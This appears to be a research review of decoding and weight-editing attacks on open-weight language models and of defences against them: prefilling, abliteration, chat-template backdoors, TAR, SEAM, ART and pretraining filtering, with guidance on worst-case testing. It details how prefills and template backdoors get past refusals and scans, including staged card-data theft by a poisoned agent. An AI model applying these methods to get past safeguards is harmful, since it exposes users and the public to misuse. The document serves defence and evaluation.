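Anthropic's change of policy is the best documented. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to developers as a way to skip preambles and enforce a format. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefills. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a maker of software for AI agents, treats this as a property of the model, whichever cloud service provides it. Customers have reported the resulting error on two forums. cormierjohn's *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, on a Databricks forum, shows it for Claude Opus 4.7, and *Bug*, a post on a Google forum, describes it for two Claude 4.6 models. It is unclear whether Anthropic made the change for safety.

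The company has also reduced access to the sampler. Version 1.0 of its Python library, released on 20 August 2026, removed the temperature, top-p and top-k settings from the methods that request text. The service may still accept these settings from other software.

The security company Trend Micro says OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service also block prefilled answers, but some other providers don't. The claim about Bedrock may be too broad, because Agno's fix depends on the version of Claude. Trend Micro found that both open and closed models were vulnerable through providers that accept prefilling.

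There is less evidence about companies that host open-weight models. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) reports that multiple commercial providers offer prefilling and that it is widely available in open-source deployments. The FAR.AI researchers also mention several services that support it. Neither source establishes what a particular host allows today, or whether it offers token probabilities and logit adjustments. An assessor has to check the host's current documentation for the exact model, since Anthropic's rule changed from one version to the next.

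### An operator who serves the model to others

An operator who downloads an open-weight model and builds a service on it takes over the host's responsibilities, sometimes without realising it. If the serving software accepts prefilled answers, the new service will too. Trend Micro recommends rejecting them as requests arrive, and advises every team deploying a model to confirm that its server checks the order of messages.

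The operator could also be the one who tampers. Remote customers can't inspect the weights or the decoder, so a change to either is equally hidden from them. The clearest case of a decoding attack evading a check that would catch a weight edit is an audit of the weight files alone. The auditor could detect an altered decoder by inspecting the serving code as well.

Operators can also be the victims. Models that people run locally often come as GGUF files, which package compressed weights with a chat template, a program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Altering the template normally changes the model's input, not how tokens are chosen, so it isn't strictly a decoding attack. But like a decoding attack, it leaves the weights unchanged, and a template can prefill an answer by writing its first words.

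In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to chat templates. When the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the modified template inserted a hidden instruction above the operator's own. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original template. Across 18 models, hidden instructions to give wrong answers cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, so a user would have little reason to suspect them.

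In staged purchases, a shopping agent with a poisoned template sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached the checkout, and the purchases still went through normally. Nothing leaked in three trials that never reached the checkout. The sample is small, but the agent software was unmodified, and an operator testing it on other tasks would have seen nothing wrong.

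The researchers also uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, and its security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, and the templates contained only ordinary formatting commands. Poisoning a template would change the checksum of the whole GGUF file, but there is usually no trusted checksum to compare it with. Developers tend to release uncompressed weights, and volunteers make the compressed versions and distribute them unsigned.

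For anyone who looks, a poisoned template is easier to detect than a backdoor trained into the weights, because it is readable text. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it line by line with the developer's official version, which catches the added lines but also flags every legitimate customisation. They also suggest that hubs scan for the suspicious combination of commands, though they admit that a skilled attacker could disguise it. Hugging Face and LM Studio had not committed to a fix when the paper appeared. A conference talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, presents an open-source scanner and proposes letting publishers sign templates as a separate component of a model.

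### Whether anyone has been harmed this way

No one appears to have documented harm to others from altered decoding settings or a poisoned template shipped with a model. Fogel and colleagues staged every harm they report. The idea has been public since July 2025, when Fogel warned about it in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (2025) on the blog of Pillar Security, an AI security company.

Six months later, Hodgkinson carried out the largest search, described in *Trust at Inference Time*, published by Splunk. It covered templates from about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 unique templates worth inspecting. Some differed from the versions shown in their repositories, but only in style or structure, or to suit different software. Hodgkinson concluded that poisoned templates were a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

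That is good evidence that the practice was uncommon, though it doesn't rule out isolated cases. Hodgkinson's count averages 1.4 files per model, while Fogel and colleagues counted about ten per repository in April 2026. If the January search covered only one or two files per model, it could have missed a template poisoned in only one of several compressed versions. The search also covered only one site at one time. Victims might not report an incident, since a subtly wrong answer looks like an ordinary model mistake.

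### A customer of a fine-tuning service

A company that sells fine-tuning can check the training examples for harmful content before using them and test the finished model before the customer gets access. Screening the data isn't enough, because harmless examples can also weaken refusals, but a safety test of the tuned model can catch that.

If the service rejects the data, the customer might turn to prefilling on the same company's ordinary model. This avoids the data check and the test of the tuned model, so a decoding attack can add risk here that fine-tuning does not. The company can still screen requests and answers for both models as long as it hosts them. If customers can download the tuned weights, fine-tuning instead adds risk that prefilling does not, because the company has only one opportunity to stop the fine-tuning attack, while a customer who relies on prefilling has to send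 every harmful request through its servers.

The company can also stop accepting prefilled answers from all customers on every model it hosts, though this would break some legitimate software, as Anthropic's change did. The developer of a downloadable model cannot impose such a change on everyone who uses it.

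## Models built to resist fine-tuning

The developer of a downloadable model can't stop anyone from prefilling its answers, but can try to make its weights harder to retrain. Success would make decoding attacks more important, because their added value depends on the attacker's best alternative, and so far the alternatives have taken little money or effort. If fine-tuning became expensive or ruined the model, an attack that needs no training might be the best one left. This would also require that the model keep its harmful knowledge, that abliteration fail, and that nobody has published an uncensored copy.

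Tamper-resistant safeguards are training methods that aim to keep a model safe after someone alters its weights. Two of the best known are TAR, which trains a model to stay safe through harmful fine-tuning, and SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeat a loop. Each time, they simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data, measure how unsafe the result is, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training minimises this quantity:

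λ_TR · E_attack [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the released weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. E is the average over many simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe. L_retain rises when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or its internal activations on that text drift from their original values. The two λs set the balance between safety and ability.

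TAR treats the simulated attack as a fixed shift in the weights. The training program computes the adjustment that would make the attacked weights safer, then applies it to the original weights. This is an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to trace how a small change in the starting weights alters every step of the attack.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team rewarded a high prediction error on harmful text, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. The team eventually found that rewarding the attacked model for spreading its probabilities evenly over all tokens worked throughout the simulated attack.

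The team tested TAR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would get 25% of them right. The post-attack scores are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
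| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

These results concern a version of TAR that hides knowledge. Another version protects refusals, which decoding attacks try to bypass, and it did much worse. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues state that they consider only attackers who fine-tune, not those who use jailbreak prompts, so they don't claim that TAR resists attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

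### Making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, accept that an attacker will fine-tune the model and try to make the result useless. Their method, SEAM, minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · L_sd

The self-destructive term L_sd is the cosine similarity between two gradients, g_a for harmful examples and g_b for harmless ones:

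L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| |g_b|)

The cosine similarity between the gradient on harmful text, g_a, and the gradient on harmless text, g_b, ranges from 1, when they point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. An attacker's training step moves the weights against g_a, which changes the error on harmless text by about −η (g_a · g_b), where η is the step size. Suppose g_a = (1, 0), g_b = (0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1. The attacker's step then lowers the error on harmless text by about 0.06, so the model keeps its ability. If SEAM has turned g_b to (−0.6, 0.8), the same step raises that error by about 0.06, and a few hundred such steps can wreck the model.

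The unlearning term L_ul raises the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and damages the model more. The term L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps its other abilities stable. Without L_up, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of random guessing. Without L_sd, harmful fine-tuning no longer damaged the model.

In one test on the 7B Llama 2 model, the attacker's harmful examples came from categories absent from SEAM's training data. The table shows an automatic harmfulness score and the average score on four general tests for fine-tuning attacks of increasing strength.

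| Attack | Undefended: harm | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harm | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harm score exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%, and report that none of their main attacks achieved this. However, the weakest attack in the table narrowly met these criteria. They did not test SEAM on very large models, and they leave it to others to design attacks that target one harmful skill while preserving the model's general ability.

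SEAM's defense works through gradients, so it affects only someone who trains the model. Prefilling an answer requires no gradients, so it does not trigger the defense.

### Whether the protection lasts

Other researchers have since attacked these safeguards, and fine-tuning has usually remained practical. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested the biosecurity version of TAR. It used the original code to run three of the original attacks five times each, with a different random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of a training run) each time. The best run of each attack scored above 60% on the biosecurity questions, close to the undefended model. In the original tests, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the other had reached about 45%.

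Averaging over attacks hides this problem because an attacker needs only one success. If an attack works in one run out of five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10).

The defence also weakened when the team replaced the custom training program with a standard one, or slightly changed the early part of training. TAR seems to work partly by making an attacker's first training steps unstable, so attacks that avoid this instability recover most of the lost accuracy.

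Qi and colleagues also showed that TAR had hidden the knowledge without deleting it. They fine-tuned the model only on ordinary biology text that TAR was supposed to leave intact, and its score on the dangerous questions largely recovered. Recovering the knowledge from an earlier release required no retraining. That release scored near 25% on the standard test, but above 45% when the researchers put the questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers. A later release fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. If a change of format can bring out supposedly deleted knowledge, a decoding attack might too.

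They did not retest the version that protects refusals, because the original paper had reported only marginal gains for it. They acknowledge that such defences may make attacks take more effort in some cases. They compare honest claims about these defences to the ratings of safes, which certify that a safe resists particular tools for a set number of minutes.

Broader tests gave similar results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five protected versions of Llama 3 8B, one of them made with TAR. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, and kept only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. For every model, at least one of these attacks raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

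Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured safety throughout an attack instead of only at the end. At each checkpoint t, they multiply the model's error rate on biosecurity questions by its average accuracy on three general tests, then add up the results over the attack:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

TAR's model had the lowest score of the eleven tested, 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. TAR's safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144. Random guessing on four-option questions would give about 0.75 and 0.25, so the TAR model was probably often failing to give a valid answer. The score multiplies safety by capability, so a broken model counts against TAR. For preventing misuse, however, collapse under harmful training is a success, and SEAM is designed to cause it. But TAR's collapse may come from a poorly chosen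 attack, as the retests by Qi and colleagues suggest.

SEAM has had less outside testing. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav fine-tuned protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B on data that was 10% harmful. The attack succeeded on 76.6% of requests for the undefended model, 73.4% for SEAM and 50.4% for TAR. SEAM's inventors had reported a harm score of 9.5% with 20% harmful data, compared with 76.6% without the defence. The two tests used different models and judges, and Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on a different dataset. SEAM's protection may therefore depend heavily on how the developer applies it.

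### Attacks that involve no training

The main experiment by Kuo and colleagues comes closest to testing whether decoding attacks matter more once a developer has defended against fine-tuning. They applied TAR and SEAM to several small models, then attacked them with abliteration and prefilling. They call both inference-time attacks, although their abliteration permanently changes the weights. For prefilling, they used the same generic, agreeable opening for every request. For abliteration, they tried 96 versions of the edit on the 8B model and counted a request as a success if any version produced a harmful answer.

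The table gives the success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for three sets of harmful requests. The last column comes from a separate test of a single edit that the researchers had chosen in advance using other requests.

| Requests and safeguard | No attack | Generic prefill | Abliteration, best of 96 edits | Abliteration, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | not reported |
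| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 58% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 6% |
| AdvBench, undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% | not reported |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 84% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% or 68% | 30% |
| HarmBench, undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% | not reported |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 8% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% or 77% | 40% |

Generic prefilling added at most 9 points to the success rate on either protected model. Abliteration, a weight edit, added far more, especially on SEAM, whose trap does nothing against an edit that involves no training.

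But the comparison favors abliteration, which had up to 96 tries per request while prefilling had one. With one edit chosen in advance, abliteration got harmful answers from the TAR model to 6% of the BeaverTails requests, compared with 9% for prefilling. On SEAM, the single edit did much better than prefilling on two of the three request sets and slightly worse on HarmBench, where five chosen edits would have gotten harmful answers to 90% of requests.

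Some of the paper's tables also give different figures for the same result. The best-of-96 result for TAR on HarmBench is 33% in the main table and 77% in two others. The 33% can't come from the same search, since one edit alone reached 40%. If 77% is right, TAR is much less resistant to abliteration than the main table suggests. On AdvBench, the figures for TAR are 62% and 68%. For the 1B Llama model with SEAM, abliteration succeeds on 23%, 38% or 43% of BeaverTails requests, depending on the table.

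TAR's resistance also has drawbacks. Before any attack, the undefended model scored 68.0% on a general knowledge test, the SEAM model 63.0% and the TAR model 47.4%. Abliteration changed these scores by less than two points. The TAR model answered 29% of the HarmBench requests without any attack, four times the rate of the undefended model.

The weak prefilling result is little evidence about the safeguards, because the same opening barely worked on the undefended model either. It is also little evidence about better prefills, because the FAR.AI researchers had far more success with many openings or tailored ones. The abliteration results show roughly how much repeated tries can help. On SEAM and BeaverTails, one randomly chosen edit succeeded on 4% of requests, while at least one of twenty succeeded on 39%. If the tries had been independent, that figure would have been 56%, so some requests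 resist every edit. Twenty different openings might produce a similar gain, but Kuo and colleagues tested only one.

Prefilling mattered more on smaller models. Against a Qwen model of 1 to 2 billion parameters with SEAM, the generic prefill raised the success rate from 1% to 34%, while abliteration reached only 16% and the two together 63%. On a 3B Llama model with SEAM, abliteration alone reached 41%, prefilling alone 20% and the combination 80%. These are the clearest cases of a decoding attack adding to the effect of a weight edit on a model built to resist fine-tuning. They show added risk only if fine-tuning fails on these smaller models, and the paper tested fine-tuning only at 8B.

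*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested a stronger form of prefilling that combined a prefilled opening with malicious standing instructions. It also separately tested removing the refusal direction from a model's activations. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7B model with safety built into its pretraining, and a 1B Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard like SEAM. Harmful answers increased substantially, and the study concludes that safeguards against fine-tuning remain brittle under attacks that need fewer resources. This is stronger evidence that decoding attacks add risk than the generic prefill result, although the models are again small and the malicious instructions may account for part of the increase.

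### Training against abliteration

If attackers can turn to abliteration when fine-tuning fails, a developer could simulate that attack too. Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. At intervals during training, the program computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it helps a harmful answer most. It then makes that edit on a copy and minimises:

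L = −γ_ar · log(CE_edited(harmful answers)) + γ_ret · CE_original(refusals)

CE is the prediction error that ordinary fine-tuning reduces. The first term pushes up the error on harmful answers after the edit, and the second keeps the unedited model refusing. The γs set how much each term counts. As in TAR, the program computes the first term's gradient on the edited copy and applies it to the original weights.

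The researchers added ART to a 1B Gemma model and measured success rates on BeaverTails:

| Starting model | Abliteration | With ART | Abliteration and prefill | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 66% | 56% |

The success rate of prefilling alone fell from 20% to 5% on the undefended model and from 16% to 2% on the SEAM model. But after the attacker edited the weights of a model defended only with ART, adding the generic opening raised the success rate from 49% to 67%. A defence against weight edits can therefore increase how much a decoding attack adds.

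ART's main drawback is that it can make a model refuse more harmless requests. It raised the share of harmless requests refused from 0% to 11% on the undefended model and from 3% to 9% on SEAM, but lowered it from 13.5% to 5% on TAR. The quality of answers to harmless requests, measured by their overlap with reference answers, fell slightly on the undefended model and rose slightly on the others. Many users would notice a model refusing one harmless request in nine, though Kuo and colleagues call the drawback modest.

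On the 8B Llama model, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did not protect against fine-tuning. When ART was combined with TAR, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. These rates come from a different judge than the one used in the main table. Under this judge, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR alone on BeaverTails, compared with 26% in the main table. ART's simulated attack edits one layer at a time, and the researchers did not test ART against newer methods such as ARA.

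### Leaving the knowledge out

All these safeguards are meant to block access to knowledge the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to prevent models from acquiring such knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed.

Their filter has two stages. It first searches each document for terms from a list drawn from biosecurity papers. More than 91% of the documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier, trained on documents experts had labelled, reads the rest and decides which to remove. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the term list had flagged, about 8%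 of the pretraining documents. They replaced the removed text so that each model trained on the same amount of text.

The filtered models scored low on biosecurity questions and showed no loss of unrelated ability. They still resisted substantially after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. Safeguards added after pretraining had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. At the $20 per million training tokens assumed earlier, 300 million tokens would cost $6,000, compared with $10 for a job that only removes refusals. The attacker would also have to find that much relevant text.

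A decoding attack can extract little from such a model. Suppose a procedure involves ten choices, each with four options, and the filtered model assigns all four equal probability. A prefilled opening can make the model write out a full procedure, but the chance that every choice is right is about one in a million (0.25^10). Sampling a million answers would probably produce a correct one, but the attacker would have to recognise it, and someone able to do that would have little need for the model. Steering fails for a similar reason. If the large model gives each option a probability of 0.25, the small models alone determine the choice, so the answer is no better than theirs.

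Filtering protects a model only while it lacks the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. If a model were trained to refuse to work with such documents, a decoding attack could bypass that refusal. But fine-tuning could easily remove it too, because filtering doesn't make refusals harder to remove. A safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text helped with supplied documents, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieval.

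The evidence for filtering pretraining data comes from small models that the researchers did not turn into chatbots, and they removed only one subject from the data. Filtering is probably hardest for skills that harmless work also needs, such as finding bugs in software. Developers have to filter the data before pretraining, so this can't protect models that are already public.

### The added value of a decoding attack in four cases

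If a model still has the harmful knowledge, how much a decoding attack adds depends mainly on how deep the model's refusals go and how hard it is to fine-tune. The table uses invented values on the same 0 to 1 scale as before. A decoding attack is worth 0.82 against shallow refusal and 0.40 against deep refusal. Fine-tuning is worth 0.80 when it is easy and 0.20 when it is hard. Abliteration, where it works, is worth 0.75.

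| | Fine-tuning cheap | Fine-tuning costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal shallow** | 0.02, whether or not abliteration works | 0.62, or 0.07 if abliteration works |
| **Refusal deep** | 0, whether or not abliteration works | 0.20, or 0 if abliteration works |

Most current open-weight models belong in the top left cell. TAR and SEAM are designed to move models into the right-hand column, but the fine-tuning results put TAR only part of the way there, and SEAM's position is disputed. Abliteration works well on SEAM, so decoding attacks would add little even if fine-tuning failed. The top right cell would matter most for a future safeguard that stopped both fine-tuning and abliteration but left refusals shallow. An uncensored copy worth 0.85 would bring all four cells to zero, but that safeguard would also make such a copy harder to produce.

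## Testing a model's worst case before release

A developer can only find out which of these cases a new model belongs to by attacking it. Ordinary safety tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests, while a worst-case evaluation measures the most harm someone can make it do. Developers of open-weight models need that result before release, but they have not always looked for it. Meta's testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly included no attempt to tamper with the models (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

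The tests below are ordered by the resources they need, from least to most. If any test shows more harm than the developer will accept, the developer can stop testing and withhold the weights. A test that shows no harm is not a reason to stop, because a different attack may still succeed.

### Choosing requests and matched tasks

The evaluator first chooses which attacker and harm to test for, then collects requests that this attacker would make. The requests should be unambiguously harmful, because answering or refusing a borderline request is weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous. Using more requests makes the measured success rate more precise. With 179 requests, the size of the main set in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

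Evaluators should develop their attacks on requests outside the test set, because otherwise the success rate partly reflects how well they fitted the attack to the test. For gpt-oss-120b, the FAR.AI researchers studied the model's answers to borderline requests that were not in the test set before they wrote their tailored opening.

Each harmful skill also needs a harmless task that draws on the same ability. Wallace and colleagues built one for laboratory work. PhD biologists wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. They then introduced an error into a step and described what would go wrong. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each. Twelve other experts answered one question per procedure to set a human baseline.

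If the model fails the harmless tasks, an attacker who gets past its refusals gains little, and the evaluator can concentrate on whether fine-tuning would add the missing skill. If it does well, only its refusals keep an attacker from using that skill, so every later step matters. The evaluator will need to repeat the tasks after each attack to measure how much ability the model has kept.

### The untouched model and the number of tries

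Next, the evaluator puts each harmful request to the unmodified model, with as many tries as the attacks will get. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering a request on each try. Over 115 independent tries, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.98^115, or about 90%. An attack that tried 115 different openings and succeeded on 90% of requests might therefore be no better than repeating the request. This is why the FAR.AI researchers also made every request 115 times without an opening.

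They matched a second source of luck, which comes from reporting the best of many results. Their headline figure for each model is the success rate of its best kind of opening out of 23, with five tries each. For the baseline, they split the 115 plain answers into 23 groups of five and reported the best group. If every request had a 2% chance of success per try, five tries would succeed on 9.6% of requests on average, but the best of 23 groups would reach about 14% on 179 requests by chance alone.

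The 90% figure assumes that all requests are equally easy, which they are not. An average of 2% per try can come from very different models:

| Chance of an answer on each try | Requests answered at least once in 115 tries |
|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 90% |
| Close to zero for most requests, much higher for a few | about 40% |
| 100% for one request in fifty, zero for the rest | 2% |

The middle row uses a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α = 0.2 and β = 9.8. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this family to predict success over many tries from a smaller number. They count how often each request succeeds in n tries, fit α and β to the counts, and extrapolate to N tries:

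success after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n tries) · (n / N)^α

In the middle row, a 40% success rate after 115 tries gives a rate of 1 − 0.60 × (115/1,000)^0.2, or about 61%, after 1,000 tries. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any one try, so extra tries raise the success rate slowly.

Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A naive baseline was off by about 12 points. The team also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the request did worse than another attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth. An evaluator who tries each attack only once may therefore discard the more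 dangerous one.

The fitted values hold only for one combination of model, attack, judge and set of requests, so a curve fitted to the untouched model can't predict how well prefilling will work.

The number of tries a test should allow also depends on whether failed attempts would hurt the attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking problems. They consider that feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching published source code for flaws, but a deterrent for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. An attacker can also see whether a hacking attempt worked, but can't tell from an answer about a laboratory procedure whether it is correct.

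If the untouched model answers most requests within a realistic number of tries, its refusals are a weak barrier, and the evaluator can assess how useful the answers are. If it answers few, the evaluator can report that rate for ordinary use and then attack the model.

### Errors by the judge

Trying each request many times gives both the model and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful. With 115 tries per request, it would make at least one such mistake on 69% of requests, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on those requests.

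If people check a sample of the judge's labels, the evaluator can correct the rate for single answers:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

f is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags, and h is the share of harmful answers that it flags. With f at 2% and h at 80%, a measured rate of 3% corresponds to a true rate of 1.3%, while a measured rate of 60% corresponds to 74%, so the judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. Showing that f is below 1% requires about 300 harmless answers without a single false alarm.

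Requiring two judges to agree, as the FAR.AI researchers did, reduces false alarms. If each judge independently misjudged 1% of harmless answers, both would be wrong on about one harmless answer in 10,000, and about 1% of requests would produce a false alarm within 115 tries. But two language models probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging answers that sound alarming and contain nothing useful, so the real rate lies between 1% and the rate for a single judge.

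It's safer for people to read the answers that decide the result. For each request, they can start with the highest-scoring answer and stop at the first one that is actually harmful. On a set of 179 requests, they could need to read only a few hundred of more than 20,000 answers.

Judges also miss harmful output. Some attacks garble the text, so the FAR.AI team cleaned it up automatically before scoring. For reasoning models, the judge has to see the reasoning as well as the final answer. When a test finds no harm, someone should read a sample of the responses scored as refusals.

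### Answers too rare to sample

Suppose the untouched model refuses all 115 times. Its true chance of answering could still be well above zero. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, turn a count of harmful answers into an upper limit on the chance that the next one will be harmful. With no harmful answers in n tries, the limit at 95% confidence is:

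p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 115 tries at a request all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per try is about 2.6%. If the true chance were that high, an attacker who tried another 115 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed tries per request, or more than half a million answers for 179 requests. The limit also assumes a judge that makes no mistakes, and it covers only one request under one set of sampler settings. It doesn't apply to an attacker who controls decoding, because they draw answers from a different distribution.

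An evaluator who holds the weights doesn't have to wait for a rare answer to turn up. The model provides a probability for every token, so a program can calculate the chance of any particular opening by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The evaluator can then force that opening and measure how often harm follows:

P(harmful answer) ≥ P(opening) × P(harmful answer, given the opening)

If an opening has a one-in-a-million probability and leads to a harmful answer half the time, the untouched model will give a harmful answer this way about once in two million tries, too rarely for any realistic amount of sampling to find. Prefilling that opening raises the chance to one in two. Multiplying each opening's probability by how often it leads to harm, then adding the results for several openings, none of which begins with another, gives a better estimate of the untouched model's risk.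 The total is still a minimum, because nobody can list every opening that leads to harm.

This is a simple form of importance sampling, in which a tester makes a rare event common and then corrects for the change. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a related problem, the chance that a small model gives a particular output on a randomly drawn input. One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the output and corrects for how unusual those inputs are. The other fits a probability curve to the model's logits on ordinary inputs and estimates the chance from the curve's tail. Both groups beat plain sampling, and the search methods did better than curve fitting.

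A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), covers events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Its method splits the model's internal activation for each input into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs yield a million combinations. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently, which may not be true of real activations.

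These methods cannot yet settle a release decision. They estimate the probability of one specified token, but a harmful answer can take many forms and only a judge can recognise it. Wu and Hilton themselves argue that stronger worst-case guarantees need new methods.

### Decoding attacks

If a decoding attack produces the harmful behaviour, the evaluator has proof that the model is capable of it, but a failed attack doesn't show whether a different one could succeed.

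On gpt-oss-120b, prefilled openings in the reasoning stage succeeded on 25% of requests, while prefilled openings that skipped that stage succeeded on at least 99%. Both tests used the same weights, requests and judges. An evaluator who ran only the first test could have reported that prefilling fails on 75% of requests.

The FAR.AI researchers found the second method by reading the failures. Usually the model explained in its reasoning why it should refuse, and then refused. Occasionally it ended its reasoning early and gave a harmful answer, so the researchers had the idea of skipping the reasoning. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, the success rate also rose, from 32% with the best general-purpose opening to 55% with a tailored one and 84% after a further adjustment.

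The evaluator can start with sampler settings and general-purpose openings, which take almost no effort to try, before tailoring openings to the model. Testing only one kind of opening is not enough because, across six large models, one of the simplest kinds succeeded on about 20% of requests and the best kind on 74%. Logit steering can come last because it needs an unsafe small model.

If an attack succeeds on most requests and scores on the harmless tasks hold up, refusals won't stop anyone who can run the model. The evaluator can then stop looking for decoding attacks and test whether weight edits produce better answers. If the attack succeeds but the scores collapse, the evaluator should look for an attack that lowers them less before concluding that the model is of little use to attackers. If every attack fails, the report should list the attacks and the number of tries, and testing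 should continue.

### Testing whether removed knowledge returns

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. Published tests of unlearning mostly use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so produces one answer per question. Scholten and colleagues report that ordinary sampling recovered most, if not all, of the supposedly removed information. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists sampling among its methods for recovering such knowledge, along with storing the model's weights in fewer bits.

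Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how leakage grows with repeated tries. Their metric is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. Generating exactly k answers and taking the worst gives a noisy estimate, so they generate a larger number n and average over every possible choice of k. If c of the n answers reveal the secret, the chance that at least one of k does is:

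1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

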